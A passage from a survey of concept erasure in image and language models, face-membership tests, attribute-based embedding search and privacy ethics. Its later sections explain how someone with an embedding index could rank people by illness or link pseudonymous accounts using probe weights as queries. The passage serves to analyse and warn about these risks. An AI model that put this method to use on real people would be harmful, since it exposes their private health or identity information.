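A small total error can still include damage to the concepts that should stay. Suppose the target concept is c = (1, 0) and the kept concepts are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Because c is the difference between the two kept vectors, any matrix that changes c's output must also change the output of at least one kept concept. As a compromise, UCE moves the target's output two thirds of the way to the substitute's and each kept concept's output half as far. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that UCE disturbs a kept concept more when it overlaps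 more with the target, where overlap is measured after a rescaling similar to LEACE's whitening.

Their own method uses two projections. One replaces the hand-picked substitute with the projection of c onto the subspace of several safe concepts, which usually makes the edit smaller. The other prevents the edit from affecting the kept concepts. If x is what remains of c after subtracting its projection onto their subspace, the new matrix is

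W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)xᵀ / ‖x‖².

The output for a kept concept p stays the same because xᵀp is zero, and the output for the target c becomes exactly W₀c* because xᵀc equals ‖x‖². This fails in the example above because the kept concepts span the whole plane, which makes x zero. With many kept concepts, the method can protect only the directions that matter most to them, so it does them some damage.

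Zhang and colleagues removed one object or artist at a time and used image classifiers to check whether the generated pictures still showed what the prompt described. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points.

| Model and content | Target recognised before | After UCE | After double projection | Loss on other content, UCE | Loss, double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten objects | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
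| Stable Diffusion 1.4, five artists | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| FLUX, ten objects | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Both methods take a few seconds, while methods that retrain the model take minutes or hours. Double projection still causes some loss because Stable Diffusion adds information about word order to the vectors, so the vectors that reach the matrix differ slightly from the ones the edit protects. The tests didn't include people, and the advantage over UCE was small for artists' styles.

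### Removing a topic from a language model

A language model can express a body of knowledge in many ways, so there is no single name to redirect. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) to remove such knowledge. The method has three aims: innocence, meaning the edited model shows no trace of the knowledge; seamlessness, meaning it still writes fluently when a prompt raises the topic; and specificity, meaning it keeps its other abilities.

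ELM uses the original model to work out what a less knowledgeable one would write. For each text about the topic, it computes the probability of every possible next word three times: without an introduction, after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents the writer as a novice. The edited model then learns to give each word a probability proportional to

P(word) × (P(word | novice) / P(word | expert))^η,

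where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the topic is Harry Potter and the next word is either "Hogwarts" or "school". The model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.6 without an introduction, 0.8 as an expert and 0.2 as a novice. With η = 1, the two words get weights of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6, so the probability of "Hogwarts" falls to about 9%.

Training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on other texts. Smaller models are also trained to write fluently about the removed topic. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

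Gandikota and colleagues' full method reduced Zephyr's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Its general knowledge score fell only to 56.6%. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the biology score fell from 82.7% to 33.1% and the general knowledge score from 80.8% to 78.4%. The method worked less well for removing Harry Potter from a Llama 2 model. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above guessing, but two older methods reduced it less, to 51.0% and 58.6%.

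ELM made Zephyr's text on the removed topics somewhat less fluent. The text became harder for a separate language model to predict, with perplexity rising from 6.0 to 10.9, but an older method called RMU raised it to 24.8. Linear probes of the edited Zephyr's inner layers performed near chance, though nonlinear probes might still find traces. Gandikota and colleagues also warn that someone could use ELM to remove legitimate knowledge without telling users.

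### Damage to related content

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured what else disappears when a developer removes a concept from an image generator. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers over 100 concepts and pairs each concept to be removed with related ones that should remain, such as "cat" with "tiger", or Van Gogh with Cézanne. They applied five removal methods to Stable Diffusion, wrote more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images for each prompt. They used CLIP to check whether the images showed the requested content. The table gives the percentage that did.

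| Method | Removed object | Similar objects | Removed artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE did the least damage but also removed the least of what it was supposed to. Receler removed the most, but it also removed two thirds of the model's ability to imitate similar artists. Removing Degas, for example, visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Images that still showed the right content often had distortions such as misplaced body parts. Eleven people compared pairs of images of related concepts and generally preferred the quality of those from the unedited model.

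An obvious remedy is to add the related concepts to the list of things to keep. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and protected "tiger" and "panther", the related images improved but remained worse than before the edit. As they protected more similar animals, cats began to reappear.

Language models have the same problem. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the edited model answers badly, even though the removed material doesn't contain the answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to questions about harmless images. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that suppressed content, including the identity of a face, can often return after small changes to the model.

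### Removing a whole person

A model that answers questions about images may link a person's name to their face, documents and relatives, so removing one link can leave others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested this with 60 invented people. They trained six models on the people's profiles, then used seven existing methods to try to remove five of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the five removed people in one of the stronger results. It comes from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and a method that edits mainly the language side of the model.

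| Question | Before learning the profiles | After learning | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this person's attribute? | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 |
| Whose attribute, record or image is this? | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Do these two items belong to the same person? | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Who or what fits these combined clues? | 28.9 | 71.1 | 33.3 |

Most scores fell almost to where they had been before the model learned the profiles, but the model became better at linking two items to the same removed person. The correct answer to these linking questions was always yes, but a general shift toward answering yes doesn't explain the improvement, because the score for the 55 other people fell from 52.3% to 30.2%. Such a shift may explain a similar rise in the smallest Qwen model, where the score went up for everyone.

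The result also depended on the direction of the question. Among facts that the 8-billion-parameter model had previously answered in both directions, after removal it could still name the attribute from the person for 4%, but the person from the attribute for 60%. The edit also reduced the model's accuracy on the attributes of people it was supposed to retain, from 100% to 64%. A developer who tests only direct questions about the removed person would miss both problems.

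### Testing whether a model has learned a face

Before asking for removal, a person may want to know whether a model's training data included pictures of them. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that searches by one attribute, identity, using photographs of the person's face as queries. The tester puts the person's name in a list of 1,000 names, and CLIP ranks captions containing each name, such as "a photo of [name]", by their similarity to each photograph. The tester repeats this with 21 caption wordings. If the person's name ranks first most often under at least one wording, the tester concludes that the training data included pictures of the person with their name.

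To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers trained CLIP models on 2.8 million image-text pairs and added 75 pictures of each of 100 celebrities. With 30 photographs per person, the test detected more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 100 others. It detected about two thirds of people with ten pictures in the training data, and a quarter of those with only one. On models trained on 400 million pairs from the web, it detected at least 69% of people who appeared fewer than 300 times. It wrongly flagged none of the people absent from that data, but there were only eight of them. A positive result is therefore fairly good evidence that a model was trained on someone's pictures, but a negative result doesn't rule it out.

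Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use a positive result to demand that a company delete their data. But anyone who has another person's name and photographs can run the same test on them. If a developer trained a model only on data from patients with a certain disease, a positive result would reveal that person's diagnosis. The researchers also thought that a similar technique might identify unknown faces by name, as a face search engine can.

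Later tests need only a person's name. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, repeatedly adjust random noise until a CLIP-type model matches it to the name. If several attempts produce results that are closer to the name and to one another than results for gibberish are, they classify the person as part of the training data. The test requires access to the model's weights. Gibberish is also a lenient comparison, since an ordinary name may give different results from a random string even if the model never saw that person's face.

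In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison for image generators. They paired the names of 1,269 public figures with similar invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and generated four portraits for each name. If a model has learned a face, its portraits should resemble one another and differ from those for other names. This test distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 for the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.77 to 0.79 for a faster version and two FLUX models. For the more famous half of the names, the AUROC was 0.95 for the base version and 0.84 to 0.89 for the other three models.

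The test needs no access to the model's weights, so it could also work on commercial generators. But it is too unreliable to settle an individual case, and it depends on face recognition software that works less well for some groups. The software's similarity scores correlated with human judgements at 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. Alper and colleagues recommend the test only for audits, because a list of the faces a model has learned would also help someone choose targets for deepfakes.

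### What a person has to hand over

An edit like UCE can work from just a name, so the person being removed has to provide little information. But the edit may also affect others with the same name. Removing the basketball player Michael Jordan from an image generator could also remove the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan.

More thorough removal requires more data about the person. The methods that Sun and colleagues tested used the profiles, which averaged about 170 questions and answers per person. These were based on material such as photographs, fingerprints and medical or employment records. A developer who collected such a profile to honour a removal request would hold a more complete record of the person than the scattered web pages in its training data provide.

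Checking a model can also expose data. Someone who uses the CLIP test through a website gives photographs and a name to whoever runs the site, and perhaps to the company whose model they distrust. Cheng and colleagues describe a related problem, the auditor's dilemma, in which regulators would have to handle the faces they want to protect and submit them to the model. People can avoid sharing this data if the model's weights are public and they can run the test on their own computer.

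The developer also has to keep at least the name after the edit, to check the removal and repeat it in the next model. The list of people who asked to be removed is therefore sensitive too. If the developer has published the weights from before and after the edit, anyone can compare how the two versions respond to a name and work out whether that person is on the list.

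## How the same operations make search more targeted

An edited embedding and the part that the eraser removed from it can both be useful for search. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fits LEACE to language models' inner representations, using each sentence's language as the attribute to erase. The edited vector is the part that doesn't depend on language, and subtracting it from the original gives the part that does. A search engine could compare edited vectors to find the same content across languages, or compare the removed parts to find texts in the same language regardless of content.

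### Two routes to a better ranking

Suppose a lawyer has the German summary of a Swiss court case and wants the Italian summary of the same case. Each summary's embedding has two numbers. The first is positive for German and negative for Italian, and the second represents the case. The lawyer's query is (0.8, 0.6), and the table gives its cosine similarity to two stored summaries.

| Stored summary | Whole vector | Language axis dropped | Only language axis kept |
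|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.6): same case, in Italian | −0.28 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.8, −0.6): another case, in German | 0.28 | −1 | 1 |

When the search compares whole vectors, the wrong case ranks first because it is in the same language as the query. Dropping the language axis removes the similarity that was hiding the match. Keeping only the language axis wouldn't help this lawyer, but it would help someone who wants to collect German texts. The arithmetic is the same as in the chest tube example, where the axis encoded a fact about a patient.

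Search doesn't require complete removal. If the search engine multiplies the first number of every embedding by s, the similarity between the query and the Italian summary becomes

(0.36 − 0.64s²) / (0.36 + 0.64s²),

and the similarity to the other German summary is the same number with the opposite sign. The right case ranks first once s falls below 0.75. Shrinking the language number by slightly more than a quarter is therefore enough, although a probe could still read the language perfectly. An edit that would fail as privacy protection can work well in a search engine.

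The stored embeddings don't have to change either. For any matrix W, stored vector x and query q, the dot product (Wx) · q equals x · (Wᵀq), so transforming the query gives the same dot products as transforming every stored item. In the example, the lawyer can send the query (0, 0.6) to the unedited index. Its dot products with the two summaries are 0.36 and −0.36, which puts the right case first. Sending (0.8, 0) instead gives −0.64 and 0.64, which ranks them by language. Anyone who can submit their own vectors to an index can therefore search it by one attribute, even if the operator built it for general similarity.

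### Removing language from court summaries

Fan and colleagues tested the removal method on summaries of leading decisions by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which exist in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they took 1,024 cases with summaries in both. They added 1,760 summaries without their counterparts in the other language, because real collections are rarely complete. They then fitted LEACE to all 3,808 embeddings, used it to edit them, and searched the whole pool for each paired summary's counterpart. The table shows recall@1 for four of the ten embedding models.

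| Model | German–Italian, before | After | German–French, before | After | French–Italian, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 | 0.300 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| E5-small | 0.027 | 0.543 | 0.051 | 0.563 | 0.455 | 0.968 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 | 0.765 | 0.596 | 0.767 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.260 |

With E5-large, a multilingual model, the edit raised the share of German and Italian summaries matched to their counterparts from 17.5% to 82.6%. The share with the counterpart among the first ten results rose from 50.3% to 99.5%. The model's representations evidently contained information about which case each summary described, but the language difference outweighed it. French and Italian are more closely related, so there was less to correct. MiniLM, a small model for English, still failed to match almost all the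 German and Italian summaries, presumably because it never learned to represent the two languages well enough.

This test may slightly overstate how well the method works. Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser to the same summaries they searched, and Johansson's experiments showed that this can push items towards neighbours with the opposite label. In this test, the right answer always has the opposite label. The effect is probably small here, because LEACE removes only one direction for two languages and the pool contains thousands of texts. The owner of a fixed archive can also fit an eraser in the same way. But for an archive that keeps growing, the method needs to be tested on summaries that weren't used to fit the eraser.

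The gain tended to be larger when the unwanted attribute was more prominent. For each collection and model, Fan and colleagues measured the share of the embeddings' total variance that lay along the direction in which they varied most. This share had a correlation of 0.79 with the improvement in recall@1. Fan and colleagues also tried deleting this direction, which requires no labels, on summaries of US Supreme Court cases. This sometimes beat LEACE but was sometimes worse than no edit. It also drastically reduced performance on unrelated legal search tasks, so the deleted direction must have carried information that those tasks needed.

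### Other collections and outside tests

The Supreme Court summaries came from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and Oyez, a website about the court. All were in English, so the researchers erased the source instead of the language. For pairs from Oyez and Wikipedia, recall@1 with the model E5-base rose from 0.371 to 0.737. Gains were smaller for pairs from LexisNexis and Oyez, whose summaries have a similar technical style. With GIST-large, for example, recall@1 rose from 0.787 to 0.834. The summaries that changed most were short and stated the ruling but few facts. A third collection had 444 pairs of news articles, each pair covering the same event in English and another language. Erasing language raised recall@1 with E5-large from 0.436 to 0.592 on this collection.

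Erasing the source also helped to group documents by topic. The researchers pooled congressional bills, newspaper articles and executive orders, and used an algorithm to sort them into 21 groups, to match the number of official topic categories. They measured purity, the extent to which each group contains documents from a single category. With the model GIST-small, purity rose from 0.330 to 0.483. Some gains were much smaller, such as the rise from 0.273 to 0.283 for executive orders and newspaper articles with E5-large.

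An edit that helps one collection could damage the embeddings for other purposes. Fan and colleagues checked this by applying two erasers, one fitted to bills and newspapers and the other to LexisNexis and Wikipedia, to texts from standard benchmarks. On five legal search tasks, no score fell by more than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one rose from 0.197 to 0.218. Scores for judging the similarity of sentences barely changed. These tests covered two models and only erasers that remove a text's source, so they don't establish that the German–Italian eraser is equally harmless. The closest check on language erasure used 28 tasks that involve finding a sentence's translation. Scores rose considerably on a few, changed by less than 0.01 on 15, and never fell by more than 0.01.

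LEACE needs labels, which are easy to get for a document's language, because software can identify it, and for its source, because most archives record it. A change in collection methods that nobody recorded would be much harder to remove. Fan and colleagues tried generating labels automatically, but this didn't improve search. Too many labels are also a problem. Erasing the outlet had no benefit for a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into broader categories first.

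### When removing language helps

An earlier paper, *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021), found that removing language information nearly doubled mean average precision on the LAReQA benchmark for models that aligned languages poorly. LAReQA contains questions in 11 languages, and each question has one correct answer in each language.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same benchmark in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* and had more mixed results with LEACE. They also tested LEACE on CLEF, using English queries to search 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian. They compared LEACE with their own method, LANCER, which trains the embedding model itself and penalises any correlation between its embeddings and the language labels. The table shows mean average precision in per cent.

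| Model | LAReQA, unedited | LEACE | LANCER | CLEF, unedited | LEACE | LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| mContriever | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| LaBSE | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |

The pattern makes sense if the main obstacle is competition from texts in the query's own language. LAReQA has such texts for every query, but CLEF has none because its queries are in English and its documents aren't, so LEACE had less to correct there. LaBSE was trained on millions of translations, and a linear classifier identified the language of its embeddings only 81.6% of the time, compared with about 98% for the other two models. LaBSE started with the best LAReQA score, and LEACE slightly lowered it. LANCER did better than LEACE in every case, but it requires retraining the model and embedding the whole collection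 again.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, measured this competition. They ran 900 Chinese queries against 4,880 passages in ten languages and counted the wrong passages in each query's top 20 results by language. On average, 17.0 per query were in Chinese and 0.4 were in the other nine languages combined.

Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few active units from a much larger set. The researchers found the units that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language, switched them off and rebuilt an embedding of the original length. Afterwards, an average of 5.3 wrong results were in Chinese and 7.9 in other languages. They scored rankings with nDCG@20, which gives more credit for correct results near the top of the first 20 and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The average score over the ten query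 languages rose from 0.536 to 0.653. Rebuilding the embeddings with every unit left on gave only 0.541, so almost all of the gain came from the removal. The score for Chinese queries rose from 0.340 to 0.695, while the score for Russian queries barely changed, from 0.274 to 0.277.

The edit takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per embedding and doesn't require the original texts, so someone who has only a database of vectors can apply it. Unlike a fitted LEACE map, however, it requires knowing the language of every text whose embedding is edited.

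Removing language information can also have almost no effect on search. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that match captions with images and do much worse in languages such as Swahili and Bengali than in English. A linear classifier could identify a caption's language more than 99% of the time. LEACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, but recall@1 for five low-resource languages only fell from 44.1% to 43.0% with one model and from 21.7% to 21.6% with the other. Removing random directions had about the same effect on recall.

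A likely reason is that images have no language, so none was ranked too high because of it. The researchers traced the problem to the state that summarises the caption, earlier in the text network. Three layers before the final step, they replaced this state for each Swahili caption with the state from its English translation, and recall@1 rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using the state from an unrelated English caption made the results far worse than making no replacement, so the improvement came from the content and not from a general resemblance to English. The network had failed to represent the Swahili captions properly. A projection can't restore missing information, so removal helps only when the embeddings contain the information needed to find the match but something else outweighs it.

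### Searching by an attribute described in words

The second route keeps or strengthens the directions that represent the attribute the searcher wants. In *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, the searcher provides an image and a word such as "color" or "mood". A small neural network turns CLIP's embedding of the word into a matrix W and a vector b. The search engine replaces the image's embedding v with Wv + b and compares the result with the stored embeddings, which stay unchanged. The same image can therefore retrieve pictures with similar colours or pictures with a similar mood, depending on the word.

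The researchers trained the network on images labeled for several attributes. At each step, they picked one attribute, transformed a batch of image embeddings and adjusted the network to move each transformed embedding closer to the original embeddings of images with the same label and further from the others. A second objective moved it closer to the text embedding of its label. One network learned 19 attributes with 187 possible values in total.

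The matrix is essential because a shift alone favours the same images whether the query is red or blue. Adding a fixed vector b to a query adds b · x to the score of each stored image x, and that amount doesn't depend on the query. In tests on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, a shift alone raised mean average precision only from 33.8% to 35.4%, while the full transformation raised it to more than 77%. The next table gives the mean average precision, in per cent, for individual attributes.

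| Attribute | Images | Original query | Transformed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Computer-generated shapes | 23.0 | 93.4 |
| Number of objects | Computer-generated shapes | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Location | Photographs of people | 40.2 | 83.9 |
| Mood | Photographs of people | 41.2 | 85.7 |
| Camera angle | Pictures labelled by camera technique | 34.5 | 52.7 |
| Facial expression | Photographs of faces | 25.6 | 52.7 |

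Simply projecting the query onto the subspace spanned by the text embeddings of an attribute's values, such as the names of the colours, did less well. It raised the average for the computer-generated pictures to 43.8% but lowered it for camera techniques from 25.2% to 21.4%. The text embeddings for camera techniques apparently don't point in the directions along which the images differ.

The learned matrix strengthens a few directions. For one attribute, one measure of the effective number of dimensions fell from 11.3 to 5.0. These few directions contained most of the information needed to search by that attribute, which is why search improved inside the subspace they form and collapsed in the directions at right angles to it.

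Transforming the embeddings of whole collections also helped an algorithm group the images. On the photographs of people, the groups matched the true categories for 80.0% of images on average, compared with 65.2% for the original embeddings. Training with only six images per category gave nearly the same accuracy, so the method needs few labelled examples. Searchers can also combine attributes. In a search for images that matched the query in both action and location, averaging the query's transformed versions for the two attributes raised mean average precision from 48.5% to 80.9%.

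The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. When the researchers left one colour out of training and then searched for it, mean average precision averaged 58.0%, compared with 93.9% when training included every colour and 22.9% without a transformation. They also tested the trained network on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs not used in training. Search by colour improved only from 19.7% to 24.7%, and search by location from 36.6% to 47.1%. Another AI model produced the labels for this test, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. Still, a searcher probably needs labelled examples from a similar collection to get results like those in the table.

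### Asking a question about each image

A transformation can only strengthen what the stored embedding already contains. Li, Gao and Du (2025), in *Highlighting What Matters*, instead used promptable embeddings, which a model computes from an image and a question about it. To find people making a certain gesture, the search engine embeds every image with the question "What gesture are the people making in this image?" These embeddings reflect the answer more strongly than general-purpose ones would.

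To test this, the researchers wrote 9,112 queries about eight kinds of attributes in COCO photographs, such as animals, materials, weather and the number of people. Each query had one correct image among 100. CLIP ranked the correct image first for 91.5% of queries about animals but only 4.5% of queries about the time of day. Bigger models with longer embeddings had similar gaps. All-purpose embeddings seem to capture the main subject of a picture at the expense of other details.

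Promptable embeddings solved part of this problem, but they are expensive. A new question requires running a large model on every image in the collection. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut that uses only 100 sample images. If aᵢ is the ordinary embedding of sample image i, and bᵢ its embedding with the question, the shortcut replaces the query q with

(b₁ · q)a₁ + (b₂ · q)a₂ + … + (b₁₀₀ · q)a₁₀₀.

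This is a weighted sum of ordinary embeddings that gives the most weight to the images that best answer the question. A search for night scenes therefore looks for images that resemble the night scenes in the sample. The rest of the index stays the same. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the correct image ranked first or, in the last row, among the first five.

| Queries | Ordinary embeddings | Question asked of every image | Shortcut with 100 images |
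|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 14.4 | 72.7 | 47.5 |
| Time of day | 5.5 | 18.4 | 35.7 |
| Animals | 95.5 | 90.7 | 72.1 |
| All queries | 44.5 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| All queries, first five results | 58.9 | 75.5 | 67.0 |

The shortcut helped with attributes that ordinary embeddings give little weight to. It made search worse for animals, which the model already found easily and which a weighted sum of 100 images describes only crudely. Overall, it ranked the correct image first slightly less often than ordinary embeddings did.

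The two approaches require different kinds of access. Someone who has only a leaked or purchased database of vectors can transform queries but can't ask new questions about the images. The custodian, who has the originals, can do both. Using the shortcut requires the ordinary index and about a hundred original images.

### From colours to sensitive attributes

These studies searched by mostly harmless attributes, such as language, source, colour and camera angle. The closest to a sensitive attribute was facial expression, which was limited to seven broad categories of emotion in a public collection of faces. None of the studies tested whether the same methods could rank people by illness, religion or sexual orientation, or link two accounts that one person keeps under different pseudonyms, so it is an inference that such searches would work.

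Methods for removing or finding an attribute in embeddings use only vectors and labels, so the calculation is the same whether a label means "red" or "diabetic". Embeddings do contain sensitive attributes, since probes have recovered sex from brain scans and the presence of chest tubes from X-rays. A linear probe's weights can serve as a search query, and an index that ranks by dot product will then sort people by the probe's score. Cosine similarity gives the same order if the stored vectors all have length one. An attacker who can train a linear probe and submit vectors therefore doesn't need a special search method.

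Linking accounts would probably involve removing information from the embeddings. Suppose someone writes about gardening under one name and politics under another. The difference in topic separates the two sets of posts in the embedding space, as language separated the court summaries. Removing topic might bring the posts together if the embeddings also record the writer's style. Song and Raghunathan's success at identifying authors suggests that they do, but their classifier had labelled examples of every author. Someone trying to link pseudonymous accounts has no examples known to come from the same person, unless they collect them from other people and hope the same pattern holds.

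Other results suggest that searching for sensitive attributes would be harder than the searches in the published tests. The transformation from words improved search for the number of objects much less than search for colour, and its benefits shrank on unfamiliar photographs. An illness may also leave only a faint trace in someone's writing or appearance, whereas a drawing's colour is plain to see. Sensitive attributes can also be correlated with others that are easier to detect. A search for people with a certain illness might therefore return mostly older people, or patients from one hospital, and the ranking could still look convincing to a searcher who had no way to check it.

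### What a search for a rare attribute gets wrong

Even a very good ranking makes many mistakes when few people have the attribute. Suppose an index contains embeddings of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a certain illness. A searcher flags everyone who scores above a threshold. This catches 90% of the people with the illness (900 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (4,950 people).

| | Have the illness | Don't have it | Total |
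|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged have the illness, or about 15%. In general, if a share π of people have the attribute, and the search flags a share t of them and a share f of everyone else, the proportion of flagged people who really have it is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

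In this example, half of the flagged people would have the illness only if the false alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.9% and the share of cases found stayed the same.

The assumed accuracy is higher than the best attack on unedited chest X-rays achieved in He and colleagues' study. Finding 90% of cases with a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 if scores follow normal distributions with equal variance in both groups, and that attack reached 0.934.

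But a searcher can flag fewer than 5,850 people by raising the threshold. With the same normal distributions, a threshold that only 0.1% of healthy people exceed would still catch about 43% of those with the illness. The list would then contain about 435 correct names and 99 wrong ones, so 81% of the names would be correct. A low base rate therefore protects people much less if the searcher wants only a few likely cases, as a blackmailer or an advertiser might, and it gives the least protection to people whose embeddings show the attribute most clearly.

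False matches are a much bigger problem when linking accounts. If only one of 100,000 other accounts belongs to the same person, a search with the original error rates would flag about 5,000 wrong accounts and have a 90% chance of including the right one. To be useful, it would have to rank the right account at or near the top. In the linkage test on brain scans, the right match often ranked that high, but only in collections of at most 150 people. Each additional person is another chance for a wrong match to rank higher, so we can't assume the same success rate on a large website.

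The harm from these mistakes depends on how the list is used. A hospital looking for patients with a faulty chest tube could use the first search to cut 100,000 records to 5,850. Staff could then check each one and find 900 of the 1,000 patients, but the hospital would need another way to reach the remaining 100. An insurer that raised premiums for everyone flagged would overcharge 4,950 people for an illness they don't have, and would use private medical information to charge the other 900 more.

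## How consent and context separate helpful from harmful uses

The hospital and the insurer can run the same query on the same index, so the difference between their uses must lie outside the embeddings. People who write about privacy judge such uses by what the person agreed to, the setting in which the information moves, and the harm that follows. The insurer's search fails all three tests, but the tests give conflicting results for some other searches, including a few that most people would want to allow.

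### Consent as control over information

The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". On this view, a search is acceptable if the data subject has agreed to it. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for consent's power to turn a trespass into a dinner party. The test also lets each person decide for themselves. One person with diabetes may want researchers to find them for a drug trial, while another would hate it.

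Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. In the United States, a company typically posts a privacy policy and assumes that anyone who keeps using its service has agreed to it. European law generally relies on people opting in. Neither approach ensures that people understand the choice, make it freely and can weigh its risks. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, can't tell whether to use a smart doorbell. Suppose an online shop offers a 10% discount to customers who let it track what they look at. Customers get the discount immediately, but to estimate the risk they would need to know how the shop's algorithm works and what other people's data it will combine with theirs.

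Better notices don't seem to solve this. Solove describes an experiment in which simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, also criticizes the assumption that people can know every relevant fact when they consent. Embeddings make the problem worse because even the custodian can't list all the attributes they contain. A hospital's consent form for sharing patients' embeddings would have to omit some of what the patients were disclosing.

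But if consent counts for little, somebody else has to decide what people may do with their own data. Solove called this the consent dilemma in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), because paternalistic rules take away the freedom that consent should protect. Some people, for example, are happy to trade their data for discounts or free services. He later proposed keeping consent but making it weaker. A click would give an organisation only a limited licence, with duties to obtain the consent properly, respect reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risk. This is a sensible compromise, though most of the protection then comes from the duties rather than from consent. A custodian who accepts them still has to find out what patients reasonably expect and which risks are unreasonable.

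### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) bases privacy on the norms of different social contexts, such as healthcare, education and friendship, about who may share what with whom. Sharing information respects privacy if it follows legitimate norms, even if a great deal is shared. For example, patients tell doctors things they would never tell an employer, but they don't lose privacy when they tell the doctor or when the doctor takes notes.

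In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters. The table gives their values for the two searches for chest tubes.

| Parameter | Recall of a faulty tube | Insurer's search |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital | Whoever sold or leaked the embeddings |
| Recipient | The patient's own clinical team | Insurer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
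| Type of information | Presence of a chest tube | Presence of a chest tube |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence, for the patient's care | By sale, without the patient's knowledge |

Choosing a direction in the embedding space determines only the type of information being searched for. The vectors don't specify who receives the result or on what terms, so we can't distinguish a helpful search from a harmful one by the mathematics alone.

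In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, consent is one possible condition for transferring information. Others include confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. The person whose consent matters may be a parent or guardian. Nissenbaum is inclined to add the use of the information as a sixth parameter, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta suggested. This would help in assessing cases like the participating hospital in the study by He and colleagues, which receives embeddings for one purpose and uses them for another.

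A flow of information that breaks an established norm is suspect but not automatically wrong. Whether it is justified depends on how it compares with the old practice: whose interests it serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it advances the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality, for instance, protects health as well as sparing patients embarrassment. Patients who fear that their records will reach an employer may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger other people's health too. Protecting health can also be a reason to share information against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

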